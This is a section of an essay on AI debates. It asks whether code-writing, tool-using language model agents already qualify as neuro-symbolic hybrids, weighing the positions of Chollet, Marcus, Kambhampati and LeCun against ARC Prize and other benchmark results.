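### Is a tool-using agent already a hybrid?

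An agent that writes a program, runs it and fixes it after a failed test has most of the parts these critics asked for. The network proposes the program, the interpreter executes it exactly, and the test rejects bad results. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for each puzzle, as the main theme of that year's competition.

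With a code interpreter, Astra came even closer to Chollet's programmer. ARC Prize reports that it built its own tools for each game, including programs to read the board, model the game and search for plans. In longer games, these tools grew into small software libraries. But each library was specific to one game, while Chollet wants abstractions that a system can carry from one problem to the next.

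If such agents count as hybrids, Marcus and Kambhampati were right that exact software makes up for weaknesses in the bare model. The Tower of Hanoi results support this, since models with code tools solved puzzle sizes they had failed to solve by writing out every move. But developers built these agents by giving ordinary tools to ever better language models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models were a dead end.

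Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games without a code interpreter, which complicates the argument. It wrote symbolic notes, but the same neural network had to read and apply them. If the game counts as an outside checker because the board showed the result of every move, then almost any system that gets feedback is a hybrid, and a hybrid's success is weak evidence of which design is best. Case and Danger acknowledge that researchers use "neuro-symbolic" as a deliberately broad term.

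Marcus accepts the hybrid interpretation. In a July 2025 essay, he argued that o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated his position by using code interpreters. He doesn't think this is enough for AGI, and after Astra's release he dismissed the claim that AGI had arrived.

Kambhampati's design has a stricter requirement that the checker be reliable and independent of the model. An agent that misunderstands a request can repeat the misunderstanding in both its program and its tests. The agents that translated Bun had a compiler and existing human-written tests, and 19 regressions still got through. The research agents had only AI reviewers, and nobody knows how to write a program that recognises a good research idea. Tool-using agents therefore meet his requirement in much of programming and mathematics, but not in most of the work where they do badly.

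LeCun would add that no interpreter can check in advance whether a robot will drop a cup. A learned world model could make that check approximately, much as *CriticJEPA* uses one to judge proposed movements. A language model agent could in principle call such a model as a tool. Assran and colleagues have already joined V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model with about 8 billion weights, and the combined system set records for models of its size on several video question-answering tests.
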